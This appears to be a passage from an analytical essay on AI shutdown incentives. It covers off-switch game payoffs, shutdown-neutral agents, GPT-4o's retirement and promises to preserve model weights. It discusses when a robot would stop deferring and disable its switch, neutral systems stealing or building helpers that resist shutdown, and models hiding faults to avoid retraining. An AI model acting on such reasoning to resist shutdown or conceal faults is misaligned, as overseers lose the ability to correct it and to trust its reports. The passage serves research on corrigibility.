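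Each percentage point of error lowers the value of deferring by 0.1, so above a 40% error rate the robot does better to act without asking. With these payoffs, the robot defers as long as it thinks the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the robot itself. A robot that is 90% sure the action is good will defer only to an overseer who errs less than 10% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about a robot that is confident of its goal and knows that the human can be irrational. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

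A shutdown that the overseer later admits was a mistake raises the robot's estimate of how often the overseer is wrong. If the overseer was wrong in two of six earlier decisions, the estimate rises from 33% to 43%, the value of deferring falls from 2.7 to 1.7, and the robot would rather act without asking. As with graded penalties, one mistake has less effect when the overseer has a long record. If the overseer was wrong in 20 of 60 earlier decisions, one more mistake raises the estimate only to 34%, and the robot continues to defer.

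The kind of mistake the overseer makes also matters. If it never blocks a good action, letting harmful ones through gives the robot no reason to bypass it. Even if the overseer lets every harmful action through, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting without asking. If its only mistake is blocking good actions, the robot stops deferring once the overseer blocks more than two-thirds of them. This is nearly the reverse of the 1982 reputation models, in which an overseer loses its power to deter by letting a breach pass.

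Reversing mistaken shutdowns can even help, because a robot of this kind has more reason to accept shutdown if it expects the overseer to correct wrongful ones. Suppose the overseer errs 40% of the time but later reverses every wrongful shutdown, and the delayed action is still worth 8. Deferring is then worth 3.9 instead of 2. By contrast, a board that reinstates a chief executive it fired may look weak to the next one.

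All this holds only if the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human. A system with some other goal gains nothing from the human's better judgement. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is much less useful. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself.

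Thorstad is more optimistic because an emphatic request to stop is itself evidence that something may be badly wrong. In the example, if a request lowered the robot's estimate that the action is good from 60% to 45%, acting would be worth −1, so the robot would no longer go ahead. But after several mistaken requests, a system would treat the next one as weaker evidence of a problem.

The game is also played only once, so it can't show how a robot's trust would change over a series of good and bad shutdowns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human who makes mistakes, and leaves the repeated version for later work.

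### Systems that don't care about shutdown

Another approach is to make a system indifferent to being switched off. In the simplest version, designers add a bonus to the system's score when it is shut down, equal to the score it would have expected from carrying on. If carrying on is worth 6 and shutdown is worth 0, the bonus is 6, and the system gains nothing by resisting.

However, a system like this has no reason to keep its off switch working. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that it doesn't prepare for being told to shut down, so it may build helper programs that resist shutdown.

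*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training systems to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Given two futures in which shutdown comes at the same moment, the system chooses the better one. Given a longer and a shorter future, it chooses at random. Together with some other conditions, this makes the system behave as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, so it won't use any resources to resist it. Thornley calls such systems neutral and reports that the training method works on simple simulated agents.

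But the threat of shutdown can't deter a neutral system. In Thornley's example, a system that makes money for its user can either work or steal.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Earned in the first period | $1 | $2 |
| Chance of surviving to the second period | 99% | 1% |
| Earned in the second period, if it survives | $100 | $100 |
| Expected total | $100 | $3 |
| Total if shut down early | $1 | $2 |
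| Total if it survives | $101 | $102 |

A system that maximised expected earnings would work rather than steal. A neutral one ignores the chance of surviving and compares its options separately within each of the last two rows. Stealing is better by a dollar in both, so it steals, even though this almost guarantees its shutdown.

Thornley accepts this drawback but replies that the overseer can still switch the system off and retrain it to give weight to the law. If stealing then counted as $0 instead of $2, the system would work instead of stealing. So an overseer may have to choose between a system it can deter but that has a reason to resist shutdown, and one it can't deter but that will let itself be shut down. The second is probably safer when the overseer can repair the damage from a breach. It is much less reassuring if the breach can't be undone, as when the system publishes a dangerous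 model's weights.

Smaller penalties can still deter a neutral system. Suppose the operator takes back $2 right after a theft, before any shutdown. Stealing then earns $0 in the first period and working earns $1, so the system works whether or not it expects to survive. Thornley similarly suggests that people could pledge to stop supporting or trading with systems that resist shutdown. Both penalties reduce what the system can achieve in the time it has, which it does care about.

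Another difficulty is that a neutral system might prepare to resist shutdown in advance, for example by building a robot that will block shutdown only if the system's prospects turn out to be good. Thornley doubts this will happen often, because building the robot uses resources. Thornley also thinks helper programs are less of a problem with neutral systems, because the easiest helper for such a system to make is a copy of itself, which would also be neutral.

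Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes systems less useful. Suppose a system can choose to collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a longer one. An ordinary system plays the longer game, while a neutral one picks at random and averages about 50 coins. The loss grows with the number of coins in the longer game. Thornley's neutral systems can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 later, so the loss is largest when the system could do more good by extending its own life, which is also when an ordinary system has most reason to resist shutdown.

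### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o failed although the model did nothing to prevent it. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025), users had no warning, and many complained that GPT-5 lacked the older model's personality. The next day Sam Altman wrote, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that paying "Plus" subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage while it considered how long to offer older models.

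Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some users were cancelling their subscriptions. On 12 August, OpenAI made GPT-4o a standard option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. Within another week, Altman admitted that OpenAI "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

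OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it gave 15 days' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and better support for creative work. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time the company didn't give way. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

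This fits Press's view better than the view that one failure destroys a threat. OpenAI had backed down publicly within a day, under pressure from customers who could easily organise again, so users had good reason to think that protest worked. Six months later, OpenAI's interests had changed because it had better replacements and far fewer customers to lose, and this time the removal held.

In October 2026, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and the campaign to save it continued. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that OpenAI would withdraw the oldest version on 23 October. It also reported that one supporter had asked the company to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. GPT-4o is due to leave the interface altogether on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown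 Is January 14*, 2026).

GPT-4o did contribute to its own return in one sense. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that training had made the model so good at pleasing people that they came to resist its retirement. If so, a model can become hard to remove without having a plan or a preference about shutdown, just as a popular chief executive's staff can threaten to resign without being asked. An operator that discovered a dangerous fault in a popular model might face the same cancellations, although it could explain the danger to its users.

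The episode has little value as a deterrent to other models, because OpenAI didn't retire GPT-4o as a penalty for a breach. A later model that read about it would learn mainly that good conduct doesn't prevent replacement.

### Promises made to AI systems

Some developers have tried to make retirement less final. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models.

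Suppose a promise to store a model gives it a chance of running again, which is worth 6 to it. Removal then makes it lose 4 instead of 10. If resisting shutdown would use up 5, the model would have resisted before the promise but has no reason to now. The promise also weakens the threat, because the chance of removal needed to deter a breach rises from 20% to 50%. A promise that covers every released model, however it has behaved, therefore gives a model a reason not to resist shutdown but no added reason to obey.

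An operator could instead preserve only the models that comply. A model with a month left would then lose 7 if it were removed for a breach (1 from the lost month and 6 from the lost chance of running again), so a 29% chance of removal would deter it. This would give a model that is due for replacement anyway more to lose, but it would also give a model that had already committed a breach more reason to resist or hide.

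A model that admits a fault gives its developer a reason to retrain it, so the model may have a reason to hide the fault. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes how Saddam Hussein's government in the 1990s tried to reveal no more about its weapons programmes than it thought its opponents already knew. A developer that wants honest reports might have to promise not to delete a model for faults the model itself discloses.

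Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and go to court. A system with these rights would gain from continuing to trade with people and would have something to lose by turning against them. But the proposal needs courts and legislatures to recognise AI systems as legal parties, and it gives little incentive to a system whose goals money can't advance.

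A model can't easily verify a promise to keep its weights, because it can't check whether they are still in storage and the developer chooses much of what it reads in training. Developers also test models with invented threats and offers, so a later model that has read about those tests has reason to doubt real ones. An outside body could hold copies of the weights and regularly confirm in public that it still has them. This would follow Schelling's advice to hand a commitment to someone with no reason to break it.

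The developer would also have to visibly keep its side of the bargain. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites a study of armed groups whose leaders the International Criminal Court had indicted. The groups' attacks on civilians fell sharply at first, but returned to their earlier level when the court didn't lift the indictments.
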